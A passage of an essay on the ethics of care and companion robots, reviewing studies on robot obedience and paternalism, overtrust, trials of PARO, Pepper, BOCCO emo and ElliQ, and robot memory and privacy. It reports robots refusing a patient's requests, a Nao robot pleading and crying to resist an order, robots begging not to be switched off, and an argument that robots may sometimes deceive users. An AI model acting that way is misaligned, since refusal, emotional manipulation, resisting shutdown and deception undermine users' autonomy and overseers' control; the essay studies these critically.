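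More than three quarters of respondents thought the robot should obey at least some of the time if the patient owned it, compared with fewer than half if somebody else did. Almost half of those who said that a patient's own robot should always obey said that a robot belonging to someone else never should. But when asked directly whether ownership should matter, respondents split evenly. Some of them apparently let ownership affect their answers in the two cases while saying that it shouldn't matter.

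Ownership is a weak reason for refusing Emma a drink. Owning her kitchen wouldn't entitle a landlord to decide what she drinks in it. A hospital that lends her a robot has a better claim to set limits, provided it explains them beforehand. The poll also leaves out the risk of withdrawal. A heavy drinker who suddenly stops can have dangerous symptoms, including seizures, so a robot that cuts off Emma's supply might harm her. Her doctor should plan with her how she will stop.

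Some respondents suggested compromises. One wanted the robot to refuse once or twice, with some "caring rhetoric", and then obey. Another wanted the patient and the doctor to program the robot together, which would at least give Emma a say in its behavior before she was thirsty.

The respondents were readers of a robotics website who chose to take part, and they may be unusually interested in robots or unusually hostile to letting robots give orders. The percentages are therefore poor estimates of public opinion. The change between the two ownership questions is better evidence, because the same people answered both. However, asking the questions together may have suggested that ownership should matter.

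### Asking first, offering an undo, or acting alone

A system can also take decisions away from its user without refusing anything. *Designing Automation Boundaries for Trustworthy Smart Medication Support* (You and Zhou, 2026) tested three versions of an app-based system that recognises a medicine and records that the user has taken it. The first asked the user to confirm before it recorded anything, the second recorded the dose automatically but offered an undo button, and the third did everything itself, with no routine way to undo it. Participants used placebos or empty containers to act out taking a medicine on time, responding to a late reminder and picking up the wrong medicine.

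Of the 53 participants, 32 tried all three versions. You and Zhou also interviewed 11 older adults. The ratings below are averages out of 5, and those for control come from 27 people.

| | Asks first | Acts with an undo | Acts alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who ranked it first | 12 | 17 | 3 |
| Autonomy and control | 3.86 | 4.01 | 3.14 |
| Satisfaction | 4.06 | 4.31 | 3.22 |
| Interruption (higher is worse) | 3.06 | 3.31 | 2.62 |
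| Older interviewees who preferred it | 3 | 3 | 5 |

The version that acted alone interrupted people least, but few liked it best. The older interviewees were more divided. Some who favoured full automation mentioned poor memory or trouble with small screens and buttons, which made each request to confirm another chore. They chose to give up control of a small task, but several still wanted to confirm anything unusual, such as a change of prescription. Those who preferred the version that asked first worried mainly about what the system would record and send elsewhere.

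You and Zhou recommend adjustable settings, with more confirmation for riskier actions. An undo button is a good default for many people, but it helps only if they notice the mistake. If the system wrongly records that Joan has taken her blood-pressure tablet and she doesn't look at the screen, her daughter may see the record and believe it. Joan might need the system to read the entry aloud. Participants used the system in only one session, so the study doesn't show whether they would still read the confirmation messages after a month.

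### Orange juice in a pot plant

In *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?* (2015), Maha Salem and colleagues at the University of Hertfordshire studied how people respond to a robot in person. They invited 40 people to a house where a robot acted as host. The robot worked properly for half of the visitors and made obvious mistakes for the rest, such as playing music they had not chosen. It then asked the visitors to do strange things, including throwing away unopened letters, pouring orange juice into a pot plant and logging in to the owner's laptop.

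Visitors rated the faulty robot as less reliable and less trustworthy than the working one, but they were about as willing to do what it asked. Their compliance depended more on the kind of request. Most people threw away the letters, which could be retrieved from the bin, and a smaller majority poured the juice into the soil, which was irreversible.

Paul Robinette and colleagues at Georgia Tech found even stronger compliance in *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016). A robot led participants to a meeting room, and then a smoke alarm went off. All 26 followed the robot's directions to an exit, although half had just seen it guide people badly.

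A user who says in a survey that she doesn't trust her care robot may therefore still do what it says. This could be dangerous if a faulty robot told her to take a second dose of her heart medicine, which she could not undo. Her obedience also makes the robot's mistakes about the past more serious, such as wrongly contradicting her memory of whether she has taken a tablet.

However, people will do strange things for an experimenter even when no robot is involved. The psychologist Martin Orne reported in 1962 that volunteers would add up long columns of numbers, tear up each finished sheet and carry on for hours. Salem's visitors knew they were in a study and may have assumed that the letters were fake and the university could afford a new plant. A woman at home has more reason to protect her own plant, but she has no researcher nearby to step in if something goes wrong.

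### A robot that pleads

Robots can change people's behaviour by protesting as well as by giving orders. Briggs and Scheutz tested the effect of protest in *How Robots Can Affect Human Behavior* (2014). Participants had to tell a small Nao robot to knock down towers of cans, including one it had apparently just built. With some participants, the robot objected to knocking down its own tower, pleaded and eventually seemed to cry. These participants were significantly less likely to make it finish the task, and they felt less comfortable giving the order.

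Protest might be useful when an order threatens someone else, as when Matthew tells María's robot to hide her walking stick. But the robot should object that she needs the stick, not act hurt, since it has no feelings. Briggs and Scheutz themselves discuss the ethical risks of using displays of emotion to influence people. The risk is greater when a robot shows distress to the person it looks after, because she may eat her vegetables or take her walk to comfort the robot. Other researchers have since studied robots that beg people not to switch them off.

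The participants who gave in may have done so because they felt awkward or sorry for the robot, or wondered whether the experimenters wanted them to stop, rather than because they had changed their minds about whether a robot should obey. A written story removes most of these pressures. It also tells readers things that the people in it would not know. Everyone who judged Lena knew that the medicine was not essential, but a patient facing a real robot nurse would have to decide whether to believe it.

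### Students and people with Parkinson's disease

Wilson, Tickle-Degnen and Scheutz (2019) found in *Challenges in Designing a Fully Autonomous Socially Assistive Robot* that a robot can please students but still fail the people who need it. They programmed a Nao robot to help people sort a week's pills into a grid. They wanted it to protect users' autonomy by helping no more than necessary, as an occupational therapist would.

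The robot keeps a running estimate of how much help the person needs and normally gives the next level of help above that estimate. In one example, the estimate is 1.5 when someone puts a blue pill on the wrong day. The robot gives level 2 help, a hint to check that everything is on the right day, and raises its estimate to 2. If the person then moves the pill to another wrong day, the robot gives level 3 help and suggests removing the blue pills from that day. At level 4 it also points to the mistake. Each correct move lowers the estimate by 0.1.

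Twenty university students tried the task, half with the physical robot and half with a simulated one on a screen. Their average rating across 19 questions was 3.67 out of 5. Ten people with early-to-moderate Parkinson's disease then tried the physical robot and gave it an average of 2.60. The students averaged 3.85 on whether they had felt in control, and the people with Parkinson's averaged 2.5.

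Wilson and colleagues did not test the difference in ratings statistically, because they had changed the set-up between the two studies. The students had to remember a schedule of appointments that affected when to take the pills, while the people with Parkinson's had it in writing and did a practice round first. These changes should have made the task easier for the second group, so they probably don't explain its lower ratings. Technical faults stopped four students and two people with Parkinson's from finishing.

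Seven of the ten people with Parkinson's wanted more instruction or help. One knew something was wrong but could not get enough information from the robot to fix it. Some could not follow its speech, and it did not repeat itself. Wilson and colleagues had kept help to a minimum to protect users' autonomy, but a person who doesn't know what to do next has little control over the task. A better robot would let the user ask for the answer straight away, or for a hint if she preferred to work it out herself.

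The students had no reason to notice many of these problems, because they were helping to test a robot for somebody else and most probably didn't manage a complicated set of medicines. The people with Parkinson's compared the robot with the routines they already had. Most used a pill box, and eight mentioned alarms, phones, computers or other technology, often as a simpler alternative. Several said they mainly needed a reminder to take the pills.

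Most of the experiments on written stories included few people who were likely to need a care robot soon. In the Finnish nurse experiments, for example, the average age of participants was between 29 and 42. Older or ill people don't always like robots less, so researchers can't correct for the young samples by assuming that they do. People with Parkinson's disliked a robot that the students had liked, but five of You and Zhou's 11 older interviewees preferred the automatic system that hardly anyone in the wider group ranked first. In both studies, many of the people who had trouble with a task wanted the machine to do more of it.

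## Companion robots in homes and care homes

A companion robot can greatly affect its user's life without ever touching her, because she may grow fond of it. Robert Sparrow, who imagined the windowless nursing home, objected to this kind of fondness in an earlier paper with Linda Sparrow, *In the Hands of Machines?* (2006). They argue that most people want to be loved and cared for, not merely to believe that they are. A robot has no feelings for its user, so if she is comforted by thinking that it cares about her, her comfort rests on a false belief and, in their view, is not a real benefit.

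Anyone who thinks wellbeing is pleasure will reject this argument, but it is compatible with the other two views of wellbeing. If wellbeing is getting what you want, a woman who wants to be loved does not get that from a machine that only sounds loving. Most lists of objective goods include friendship, so people who define wellbeing by such a list can usually accept the argument too.

The Sparrows' argument is strong when a robot replaces a friend, but weaker when the user would otherwise be alone. Suppose a son secretly pays a neighbour to visit his widowed mother and act fond of her. She is missing something important that she would have if the neighbour really liked her, but it is much less obvious that she is worse off than a widow whom nobody visits.

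### Pretence and permissible deception

Many users may know that their companion robot isn't alive. In *Social Robots, Fiction, and Sentimentality* (2016), Raffaele Rodogno compares robot pets to fiction. People cry over characters they know are invented without thinking the novelist has deceived them. A widow who says goodnight to a robot may also be playing along, much as she might talk to a photograph of her husband.

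It is hard to tell whether the widow is only pretending that her robot has feelings, but her behaviour gives some clues. People who are pretending don't usually act as if the pretence were true. A filmgoer who cries over a murder does not ring the police. If the widow happily ignores her robot whenever her sister visits, she is probably pretending. But if she stays at home so that it won't feel lonely, she seems to believe that it can be lonely, even if she would tell anyone who asked that it is a robot. Laws that make companies disclose that a companion is artificial do little to correct this mistake, because she can know that it is a robot and still be wrong about what it feels.

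In *Robot Lies in Health Care* (2015), Andreas Matthias accepts that robots deceive some of their users and argues, from the value of trust and autonomy, that this is permissible under certain conditions and sometimes even desirable. Broadly, the deception has to serve the user's interests without reducing her control over her life or damaging the trust she needs to have in the robot. A robot that sounds pleased when a widow eats her breakfast might pass this test, but one that sounds hurt when she leaves for her lunch club would fail it.

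Somebody has to judge whether deceiving a user is in her interests, and it will often be a company that charges her a monthly fee. Deception also puts useful kinds of trust at risk. If she discovers that the robot's affection was an act, she may stop believing what it tells her about her medication.

### When the user has dementia

Dementia weakens the reply that users are only pretending. A resident may know in the morning that the seal on her lap is a robot and believe in the afternoon that it is alive. She cannot reliably agree to a pretence if she may forget that she is pretending. Staff could keep correcting her, but each correction might upset her, and she might soon forget it.

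Human carers already have to decide how truthful to be with residents. When a resident asks what time her dead husband will be home, many carers change the subject or ask her to talk about him, because the truth would make her grieve again. A carer can fit the response to that resident and that moment, but a robot seal looks and sounds alive to everyone who picks it up, including residents who would hate to be fooled.

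Deceiving a resident may also change how other people treat her. A 2020 paper in *Ethics and Information Technology*, quoted by Smithsonian Magazine, warns that relatives and carers might think a robot is meeting an older person's social needs and spend less time with her. This could harm her even if she enjoys her time with the robot, and she may be unable to complain.

A reasonable policy would be to introduce the robot as a robot, and not to argue if the resident later treats it as an animal. Staff should also ask what the resident used to be like, because a woman who always talked to her dolls and teapots is a better candidate for the robot than one who couldn't stand make-believe. If she enjoys the robot, her family should still visit as often as they did before it arrived.

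### What three trials measured

These conflicts matter only if companion robots comfort people, which researchers have tested in randomised trials. In *Use of a robotic seal as a therapeutic tool*, Moyle and colleagues (2017) at Griffith University in Australia studied PARO, a furry robotic seal, in people with dementia. In *The CARESSES Randomised Controlled Trial*, Papadopoulos, Castro and colleagues (2021) studied Pepper, a talking humanoid four feet tall, programmed to adapt to a resident's culture. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Digital Social Robots in Reducing Loneliness*, Murayama and Takase (2025) lent a small talking robot called BOCCO emo to older people in and around Tokyo.

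| | PARO | Pepper | BOCCO emo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | 28 Australian care facilities | 8 English care homes and 1 Japanese | Participants' own homes |
| Participants | 415 people with dementia | 33 residents who finished the trial | 68 lonely people, living alone, who finished the trial |
| Length | 10 weeks | 2 weeks | 4 weeks |
| Comparison | The same seal with its robotics disabled, or usual care | A less culturally adapted Pepper, or usual care | No robot |
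| Clearest benefit | Better mood than with usual care, and more engagement than with the disabled seal | Better emotional wellbeing than with usual care | Loneliness fell by 3.1 points more, on a scale from 20 to 80 |

### PARO and the plush toy

Griffith University called the PARO trial the largest ever conducted with social robots. Moyle and colleagues randomly assigned nine facilities to use the robotic seal, ten to use the seal with its robotic features disabled (in effect a plush toy), and nine to provide usual care. Residents in the first two groups spent 15 minutes alone with the seal or the toy three times a week. Researchers looked for signs of engagement, mood and agitation in video recordings.

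Residents with PARO showed more pleasure than those who had usual care, by 1.12 points (95% confidence interval 0.29 to 1.94). They also looked less agitated on the videos, but the groups did not differ on a standard agitation questionnaire. *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool* reports that both PARO and the toy reduced the time or degree to which residents showed no particular emotion, the toy slightly more so (3.58 against 3.09). PARO did better than the toy only at getting residents to engage with it.

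This trial is especially useful for the argument about deception because it compared PARO with a toy. If residents felt better because they took PARO for a living animal, its movements and cries should have made a large difference to their mood, but they didn't. Some residents may have thought the toy was alive too, so this is only weak evidence. Still, a care home worried about deceiving residents, or about PARO's price of several thousand dollars, could reasonably start with a toy.

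Other results for PARO are mixed. *How do "robopets" impact the health and well-being of residents*, a review from 2019, pooled two trials comparing PARO with standard care and found that it reduced agitation by about a third of a standard deviation, a small effect. Four pooled trials found no effect on depression. *Effectiveness of digital technologies to engage and support the wellbeing of people* describes an analysis of a ten-week PARO programme in which residents with milder cognitive impairment and less agitation benefited more. These residents were presumably also the most likely to realise that PARO was a machine.

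In *A Randomized Trial Using PARO with Minimal Caregiver Involvement on Older Adults* (2026), 85 people with dementia used the robotic seal either once or three times a week for a month. With three sessions a week, the burden on caregivers fell significantly. The residents' symptoms also seemed to improve, but the change was not statistically significant. Relieving tired staff is a good reason to buy a robot, as long as the care home doesn't describe the robot as a proven treatment for residents.

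### Pepper and the wrong sport

The CARESSES project tried to build social norms into a robot called Pepper. The fully adapted version started with information on whether a resident identified as English, Indian or Japanese. It might wave to an English resident and bring up football or the Second World War, and in the second week it moved on to topics that the resident had said they liked. The less adapted version started with a guess about the resident's culture, so it might bow to the same resident and ask about sumo wrestling. Each resident could use the robot for up to 18 hours over six sessions.

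Emotional wellbeing (scored from 0 to 100) rose from 83.0 to 89.3 among the 12 residents with the fully adapted robot, hardly changed among the 11 with the other robot, and fell from 82.8 to 67.6 among the ten with no robot. The difference between the fully adapted robot and no robot was statistically significant, but most of it came from the fall in the group without one. Papadopoulos and colleagues suggest that some residents in that group may have been disappointed to see their neighbours get a robot. They also compared 12 outcomes, which made a significant result by chance more likely.

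Loneliness fell slightly with both versions of Pepper and rose slightly without a robot, but these differences were not significant. The differences between the two versions on two measures of mental health fell just short of significance. The trial is therefore weak evidence that adapting a robot to a resident's culture does any good.

Most of the residents the researchers approached declined to take part. Of 99 who seemed eligible, 45 agreed, and ten of those dropped out before the tests began. The most common reason for refusing was tiredness. Three residents did not take part because their families refused consent, although staff had judged all the candidates cognitively able to join. A resident with capacity should decide for herself whether to take part.

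### Human operators behind a robot

The 68 people who finished the BOCCO emo trial had an average age of 82, and 64 of them were women. None had a recognised cognitive or physical impairment. Loneliness fell by 3.7 points among the 34 with the robot and by 0.6 among the 34 without one. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.4 to 5.9 points, so the true effect could be very small. Murayama and Takase had planned the trial around a difference of seven points, which they considered meaningful.

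People wrote much of what the robot said. Participants recorded messages about their day or their worries, trained operators working in shifts wrote sympathetic replies, and the robot read the replies aloud. Participants exchanged messages with the robot about five and a half times a day on average. Several said the human replies made the conversations feel authentic, so they apparently knew about the operators. The Sparrows' objection is much weaker here, because a person had read each message and thought about how to answer it.

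Murayama and Takase expect their findings to apply to automated robots too. That is possible, but the trial cannot separate the robot's effect from the operators'. A telephone service with the same staff might have worked as well. Since the comparison group received nothing, some participants may also have felt better simply because of the attention. The security company SECOM, which helped provide the service, paid for the trial, and its staff handed out the questionnaires.

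The trial also measured how often people saw or phoned friends and relatives, which is relevant to the worry that robots replace human contact. Both groups reported about 37 contacts a month before and after. The difference between the groups was 0.1 contacts, with a confidence interval from 7.6 fewer to 7.8 more. This result doesn't rule out that a robot reduced its user's contacts by nearly two a week, and four weeks is probably too soon for relatives to start visiting less.

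Smaller studies have had mixed results. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* (2026) describes one in which 30 older people living alone had an AI care robot for two months and became less lonely than 30 who did not have one. In another study, of a Korean robot called Hyodol, loneliness fell in some groups of users, but not significantly.

### New York's 95% reduction in loneliness

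In 2022 New York State's Office for the Aging announced that it would give more than 800 isolated older people a free ElliQ, a talking tabletop robot made by the Israeli company Intuition Robotics. The office's acting director, Greg Olsen, has said that the programme reduced loneliness by 95%, according to WAMC's *New York matches AI robots to isolated seniors*. This is the best-known claim about a companion robot, but it did not come from a randomised trial.

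Other accounts use the 95% figure for the share of users who became less lonely. Fry (2023), in *She was overwhelmed with loneliness after losing her husband of 65 years*, reports that 95% of users said they were less lonely. The University of Texas Medical Branch, or UTMB (2026), repeats a similar version from the company. Suppose 100 users rate their loneliness at 8 out of 10, and a few months later 95 of them rate it at 7 while the other five still rate it at 8. In that case 95% of users are less lonely, but average loneliness has fallen by about 12%. A 95% fall would bring the average down to 0.4.

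*ElliQ, an AI-Driven Social Robot to Alleviate Loneliness* (Broadbent, Loveys and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detail about the sample. Dor Skuler, chief executive of the company that makes ElliQ, is a co-author. New York's figure came from 107 older adults who had kept ElliQ for at least 30 days. If the figure is a share of users, about 102 of them reported feeling less lonely. More than 300 New Yorkers had received a robot by September 2023, but anyone who returned it in the first month would not have been counted.

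Broadbent and colleagues mention no comparison group, which is a serious weakness because lonely people often become less lonely without a robot. Dorothy Elicati, 84, got her ElliQ about six months after her husband died. She told Fry she wondered whether she could have got through that time without it. The robot may have helped her a great deal, but grief also tends to ease with time, and only a comparison with similar people who had no robot could separate the two effects.

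The way the company collects answers could also make the robot seem more helpful than it is. Broadbent and colleagues chose a seven-question survey covering loneliness, health, mood and quality of life, and had ElliQ present it to users. They do not state outright that New York's figure came from this survey. If it did, users who had lived with the robot for a month had to tell the robot itself whether it was helping them.

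Across several programmes, 173 of the 278 users the company approached answered a customer survey. 80% agreed that they felt less lonely when the robot was with them, and 56% that it helped them connect with other people. Respondents had used the robot on more days than non-respondents. Intuition Robotics' *The Impact Of The State-Funded Program On Older New Yorkers* (2024) begins its explanation of what a 95% reduction in loneliness means with how often people used ElliQ, more than 30 times a day, but a very lonely person might talk to a robot that often and still be very lonely.

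New York's figure is good evidence that most people who kept the robot liked it and felt it helped, but poor evidence of how much loneliness ElliQ prevents. UTMB is now recruiting people aged 65 and over to live with the robot for about eight weeks, and its researchers want to hear what doesn't fit into participants' days as well as what helps.

### ElliQ's code of ethics

Intuition Robotics has a code of ethics for how its robot should treat people, which appears in *Building responsible AI* and was last updated in May 2026. The code has six principles. The AI must never pass itself off as human, must act in the user's best interest and must not be used to sell her more products. It should encourage contact with other people, share her data only with specific permission, and protect her dignity when others are present.

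Under the code, the user's wishes guide all interactions, and the AI must always act in her best interest. Her wishes should also govern its unprompted suggestions "when possible". The code does not explain when that would be impossible, or what the robot should do if her wishes and her interests conflict.

*Building a companion* (Berlinger, Ackerman and colleagues, 2026) analyses the code alongside an unpublished guide to the robot's character. Two of its seven authors, Skuler and a product lead at the company, helped to write the documents, as the paper discloses. Their involvement makes it a good source on what the company intends, but a close reading of documents can't show whether robots in people's homes behave as the documents require.

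Berlinger and colleagues write that when a relative suggests a goal for ElliQ, the robot must propose it to the user and may promote it only if she agrees. If she connects the robot to her doctors or nurses, they can set some goals themselves, such as medication instructions and appointment reminders.

Suppose Joan, whose blood-pressure tablets make her dizzy, had an ElliQ. Her daughter could propose a daily walk, and Joan could say no. That is much better than in *Robot & Frank*, where Hunter chooses his father's health programme for him. But if Joan connected the robot to her doctor's surgery, the surgery could enter a daily reminder about the tablets, which she may not have considered when she agreed to the connection. She has as much right to refuse her doctor's advice as her daughter's, so the robot could also ask her whether she accepts the doctor's goals, and offer to tell the doctor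 if she declines one.

ElliQ also has limits that the user cannot change. It cannot access or manage her financial data, even if she asks, so a competent woman can't have it check her bank balance. But she can do that in other ways, and a robot that many users trust would be very attractive to fraudsters.

The dignity principle is meant to prevent cases such as a robot announcing a laxative in front of guests. ElliQ should take account of who is in the room and should not discuss medicines or medical details when the user has a visitor. To do this, it has to detect the visitor, which slightly reduces the visitor's privacy to protect the user's. Polite behavior has also proved hard to program. Elicati complained in 2023 that ElliQ interrupted her conversations with other people whenever somebody said its name.

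### How often ElliQ starts the conversation

ElliQ limits how often it approaches users each day to prevent them from relying on it too much, but the code does not specify the limit. In *Emotional intelligence is ElliQ's core strength, says Intuition Robotics* (Wessling, 2025), Skuler says the robot starts about 60% of its interactions.

These two statements are compatible because a robot can start most interactions without starting many. A robot that starts six interactions a day with someone who starts four accounts for 60% of them. But Olsen reported an average of 33.6 interactions a day in New York, and 60% of that is about 20, or more than one for every waking hour. The two figures are two years apart and may count interactions differently, so this is only a rough estimate. Still, a limit that allowed 20 approaches a day would do little to prevent overuse.

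Skuler told Wessling that ElliQ's software combines many signals into a confidence score for whether the moment is right to interrupt. At the most intrusive level, the robot turns to the user and starts talking. At gentler levels, it shows something on its screen or turns on a light. The interruptions are meant to serve goals the user has set, such as exercising more or learning something new.

Some people like this, but Broadbent and colleagues acknowledge that others were surprised or annoyed by it. They concluded that ElliQ suits people who live alone and don't think of themselves as socially active. According to *Recommendations for designing conversational companion robots with older adults through foundation models*, people in other studies found robots that start conversations rude, intrusive or patronising, or saw them as a threat to their independence.

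A silent robot would probably do little for a lonely person who never starts a conversation, so the company has good reason to make it speak first. The company could publish the daily limit and let each user lower it. A robot that runs on a language model should easily understand a request like "Talk to me less."

### The woman who skipped bingo

Martha Lipham, who uses a wheelchair, lives in a complex for older people in Elmira, New York. She told WAMC that she liked bingo night but liked ElliQ more than the people she played with, so one Thursday she stayed home to talk to it. She said she loved ElliQ and was fairly sure it loved her. She also felt less interested in going outside, where she thought things were terrible.

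ElliQ's makers try to prevent this belief. Skuler told WAMC that if a user says she loves it, the robot might thank her and add that this makes its processor overheat. The joke reminds her that ElliQ is a machine, but the reply also accepts the compliment, and a fond user could easily hear it as flirting. Skuler has described ElliQ inconsistently, telling WAMC that the design makes clear that it is "not your friend" and later telling Wessling that it becomes "a friend and a roommate" at the very least.

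The New York programme screens out people with dementia, so Lipham's belief is hard to attribute to confusion. She knew that other people thought she was only talking to a robot, and said she didn't see it that way. She doesn't seem to have been pretending either, because she acted on her affection for the robot when she gave up an evening of bingo with her neighbours. On the Sparrows' view, she exchanged a real good for an imaginary one, though she might reply that she didn't much value the bingo players' company.

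Allison Marziliano, who studies loneliness at Northwell Health's research institutes, told WAMC that a robot could harm the social lives of extremely lonely people. They tend to want less contact with others, and a robot gives them one more reason to avoid it. If Marziliano is right, the programme may be least suitable for some of the people it is mainly meant to help. One missed bingo night is too little evidence to tell whether this happened to Lipham.

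Her case also shows a conflict within the code. The robot is supposed to follow her wishes and to strengthen her relationships with other people, but that Thursday she wanted to stay in. It could fairly have mentioned that bingo started at seven, and perhaps asked whether there was anyone there she wanted to see. If she still wanted to stay in, it should have talked to her. Refusing to chat until she had been to bingo would have been hard paternalism, and rather cruel to a woman who finds it difficult to leave the building. It would be better for the volunteer neighbour who signed her up for ElliQ to offer to take her out.

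### Who the robot works for

Many people who use ElliQ do not pay for it. AARP's *How Older Adults Are Using Robots to Reduce Isolation, Bolster Health* gives the price as $60 a month plus a $250 enrolment fee, and lists agencies in New York, Florida, Michigan, Wisconsin and Washington state that provide it free. OPB's *Would you leave grandma with a companion robot?* (2023) reports that an agency in rural Washington lent robots to 20 older people for a year. Washington's Medicaid programme, which pays for health care for people on low incomes, began covering ElliQ in 2026.

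In early discussions of what they called the AI's loyalty, the company's developers asked whether a caregiver who pays for the robot should have a claim on what it learns about the user. They decided that nothing should be shared without the user's consent. Robot users in the 173-person survey gave that consent by accepting a privacy policy and terms of service, which let the company share data with its research partners. The present code is stricter, requiring specific permission from a user who truly understands what she is agreeing to.

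Agencies can also use the robot to communicate with clients. New York's staff can send informational videos through it, The Robot Report notes, and Intuition Robotics' *O3A Project Brings ElliQ Companion Robots to Older Adults* advertises easier communication between the Washington agency's clients and their case managers. This could be very useful to a client who doesn't know she is entitled to a home help. But a user who thinks of ElliQ as a friend may tell it things she would never tell a case manager, so the robot should make clear when it is relaying a message from the agency and when it is sending one back.

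The person who pays for a robot can also influence its user without seeing her data. If Joan's son covers the monthly fee and suggests a goal, she may agree only because she is afraid of losing her companion. A relative who wants her honest answer could pay for a year in advance.

Public agencies have their own interest in reducing isolation. Olsen told WAMC that social isolation costs Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older Americans, almost $7 billion, while New York's programme cost $1.4 million over two years, or about $1,700 for each planned robot. A company release on PR Newswire presents ElliQ as a way to ease the shortage of caregivers. These aims fit the user's interests as long as the robot fills hours when nobody would have come, but not if an agency cuts a weekly visit because she now has ElliQ to talk to.

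Olsen insists that the robots add to human help and do not replace it. New York could check this by publishing how many hours of human visits each user received in the year before and the year after the robot arrived.

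## What a care robot should remember, disclose and forget

A companion robot can ask a widow how her hospital appointment went only if it remembers what she told it the week before. With the same memory, it could also tell her son about a diagnosis she meant to keep to herself. She may later want the robot to forget some of what she said, and a delete button may not be enough to do that.

### Recordings, logs, facts and guesses

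Robot memory is everything a robot stores about a person. It includes recordings from cameras, microphones and other sensors, and logs of events, such as the front door opening at 10:42. It also includes facts the user has told it, such as her sister's name, and preferences the robot has inferred, such as a guess that she is more cheerful after phone calls.

Users may not realise how much a robot's sensors pick up. *Privacy at Home* (Schulz, Herstad and Holone, 2018) describes a home robot with three cameras, one of them thermal, and a radio sensor that can detect breathing or a heartbeat through a wall. But *Responsible Personalisation* (Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues, 2026) argues that the distinctive threat to privacy comes more from what a robot infers than from what it collects. A robot that logs bathroom visits, bedtimes and unanswered calls might work out that a woman is depressed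 before she has told anyone, and she probably didn't consent to that when she agreed to the sensors.

Deleting one kind of memory may leave the others in place. In 2023 American regulators accused Amazon of keeping transcripts of what children had said to its Alexa speakers, even after parents asked the company to delete the children's data. Amazon denied breaking the law but paid $25 million to settle the case.

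What a robot has learned can also outlast the records it learned from. Suppose a robot notices that a woman gets up at about 7:30 and moves the reminder to take her tablets to that time. If she deletes the log of when she gets up, the reminder will still come at 7:30 unless the robot resets it too.

A large language model may have no single setting to reset. Training adjusts billions of numbers, and each conversation used in training may slightly affect many of them, so nobody can simply find and erase the ones that hold a particular woman's diagnosis. Bell, Kwesi and colleagues (2025) warn in *Is it always watching?* that a model trained on users' data may memorise personal information and leak it. The surest remedy is to retrain the model without her data, which is expensive. Researchers are developing cheaper "unlearning" methods, but it is hard to prove that they have removed everything.

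A better design keeps memories in a separate database, which the language model reads from when it replies. The user can then delete an entry and the robot will stop using it, provided the company also deletes any summaries and backups that contain it and has not trained a model on her conversations.

### When a robot should forget

One participant in the Cambridge workshops run by Axelsson and colleagues wanted a wellbeing robot's memory deleted after every session. Deletion might suit a robot that coaches strangers, but a companion robot that forgot everything overnight would have to ask a widow about her husband again each morning.

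A robot that never forgets may keep acting on preferences its user no longer has. In a hypothetical example, a woman refuses a daily walk for 60 days because her hip hurts. After treatment, she accepts it for 14 days. If the robot gives every day equal weight, it estimates a 19% chance that she will accept tomorrow's walk. If each record loses half its weight every week, the estimate is 75%.

The first robot might stop offering walks altogether and so never detect that she had changed. Andriella and colleagues point out that such a robot can look successful by its own measures, since its predictions seem accurate and its confidence grows. They recommend that robots occasionally try something different or ask users whether an old conclusion still holds. They also treat selective forgetting as a useful function and want companies to plan from the start how they will retire the data and the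 models learned from it. If a company gave one user's learned model to the next user, it would pass on guesses about somebody else.

The framework draws on published research and on workshops that included debates among 16 experts. It is a set of proposals, and nobody has yet shown that robots built to follow it treat people better.

A care robot should remember some things no matter how old they are. An allergy to penicillin matters as much after ten years as on the first day. A refusal should also stand until the user withdraws it. If she once told the robot never to film her in the bathroom, it should remember that even if she hasn't repeated it lately.

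### Who may hear what

Older people in the European focus groups mostly accepted that a robot would pass health information to doctors but disagreed about whether it should pass it to relatives. Designers can describe such differences using contextual integrity, a theory on which sharing information respects privacy if it fits the norms of the setting. They would specify whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and on what condition it is shared. Joan, who has mild dementia and takes blood-pressure tablets, might let her robot tell her daughter when she has missed two tablets in a row, but never what she said when she refused them.

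In *Rules for Robots*, Xi and Oehlberg (2026) taught this theory to six older people in Calgary and asked them to design rules for what a robot may tell others. The participants wanted to manage the robot's privacy rules themselves, but they found it hard to turn their wishes into rules a robot could follow. They also worried about who would control the rules as they became more dependent on others. An earlier robot had fixed privacy rules that the public had helped to write. Its user could not change them, so it would be little help to Joan.

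A robot could ask permission each time, but the timing matters. *Privacy Perceptions in Robot-Assisted Well-Being Coaching* (2025) asked 200 people when a robot should request permission to share their information. Half wanted it to ask beforehand, in private, and again at the moment of sharing. All but one of the rest wanted it to ask only beforehand. Asking beforehand is sensible because a robot that asks Joan in front of her daughter whether it may mention the test results has already revealed that they exist.

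### A robot that contradicts its user

A robot's memory can also conflict with its user's. In *Who Should I Believe?*, Wang, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues (2025) showed 176 people a video filmed from the point of view of someone who comes home to a family healthcare robot. The robot announces that it is 4 pm and time for the user's medicine, but the user remembers the time as 5 pm. Participants imagined being the user and said what they would do.

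The robot treated its own record as correct in every version. In half of them it only repeated the time, and in the other half it gave a detailed explanation with system records. Wang and colleagues also varied whether the robot was sociable, with greetings, gestures and references to earlier conversations, or spoke only when necessary.

Most participants (113) sided with the robot and would take the medicine at 4 pm, while 53 would take it at 5 pm and ten gave other answers. Neither sociability nor the explanation made a significant difference to these choices, but the explanation did change whom participants blamed for the disagreement.

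| Most likely reason, according to participants | Robot gave no explanation | Robot explained | How many of them followed the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user made a mistake | 50% | 22% | 55 of 63 |
| The robot was at fault | 20% | 19% | 16 of 35 |
| Somebody else changed the record | 5% | 35% | 12 of 35 |
| The clocks had changed | 13% | 6% | 10 of 16 |

The shift in blame is less surprising given that the robot's explanation mentioned an iPad and the family's shared account, which gave participants good reason to suspect a relative. A different explanation, such as a note from the pharmacist, might have made them more confident in the robot.

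The explanation may also have slightly affected what people chose. Among those who picked one of the two times, 73% followed the robot when it gave no explanation and 63% when it gave one. The difference could be due to chance in a study of this size, but it fits the pattern in the table, since people who suspected a relative were less willing to trust the record.

Wang and colleagues interpret the results as showing that people tend to trust robots too much. The strongest evidence is that 28 people followed the robot even though they thought it was faulty or that someone had changed its record. The interpretation is less certain for the rest, because participants never learn from the story which time was correct, and many people do forget when to take their tablets. Participants were also judging a stranger's memory, and might have defended their own more firmly.

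### When the user's memory is failing

The participants' average age was 41, and the study did not cover memory loss. A woman with dementia may have even more reason to give way, because people often tell her she has forgotten something and they are often right. If the robot is wrong, she is also less likely to notice.

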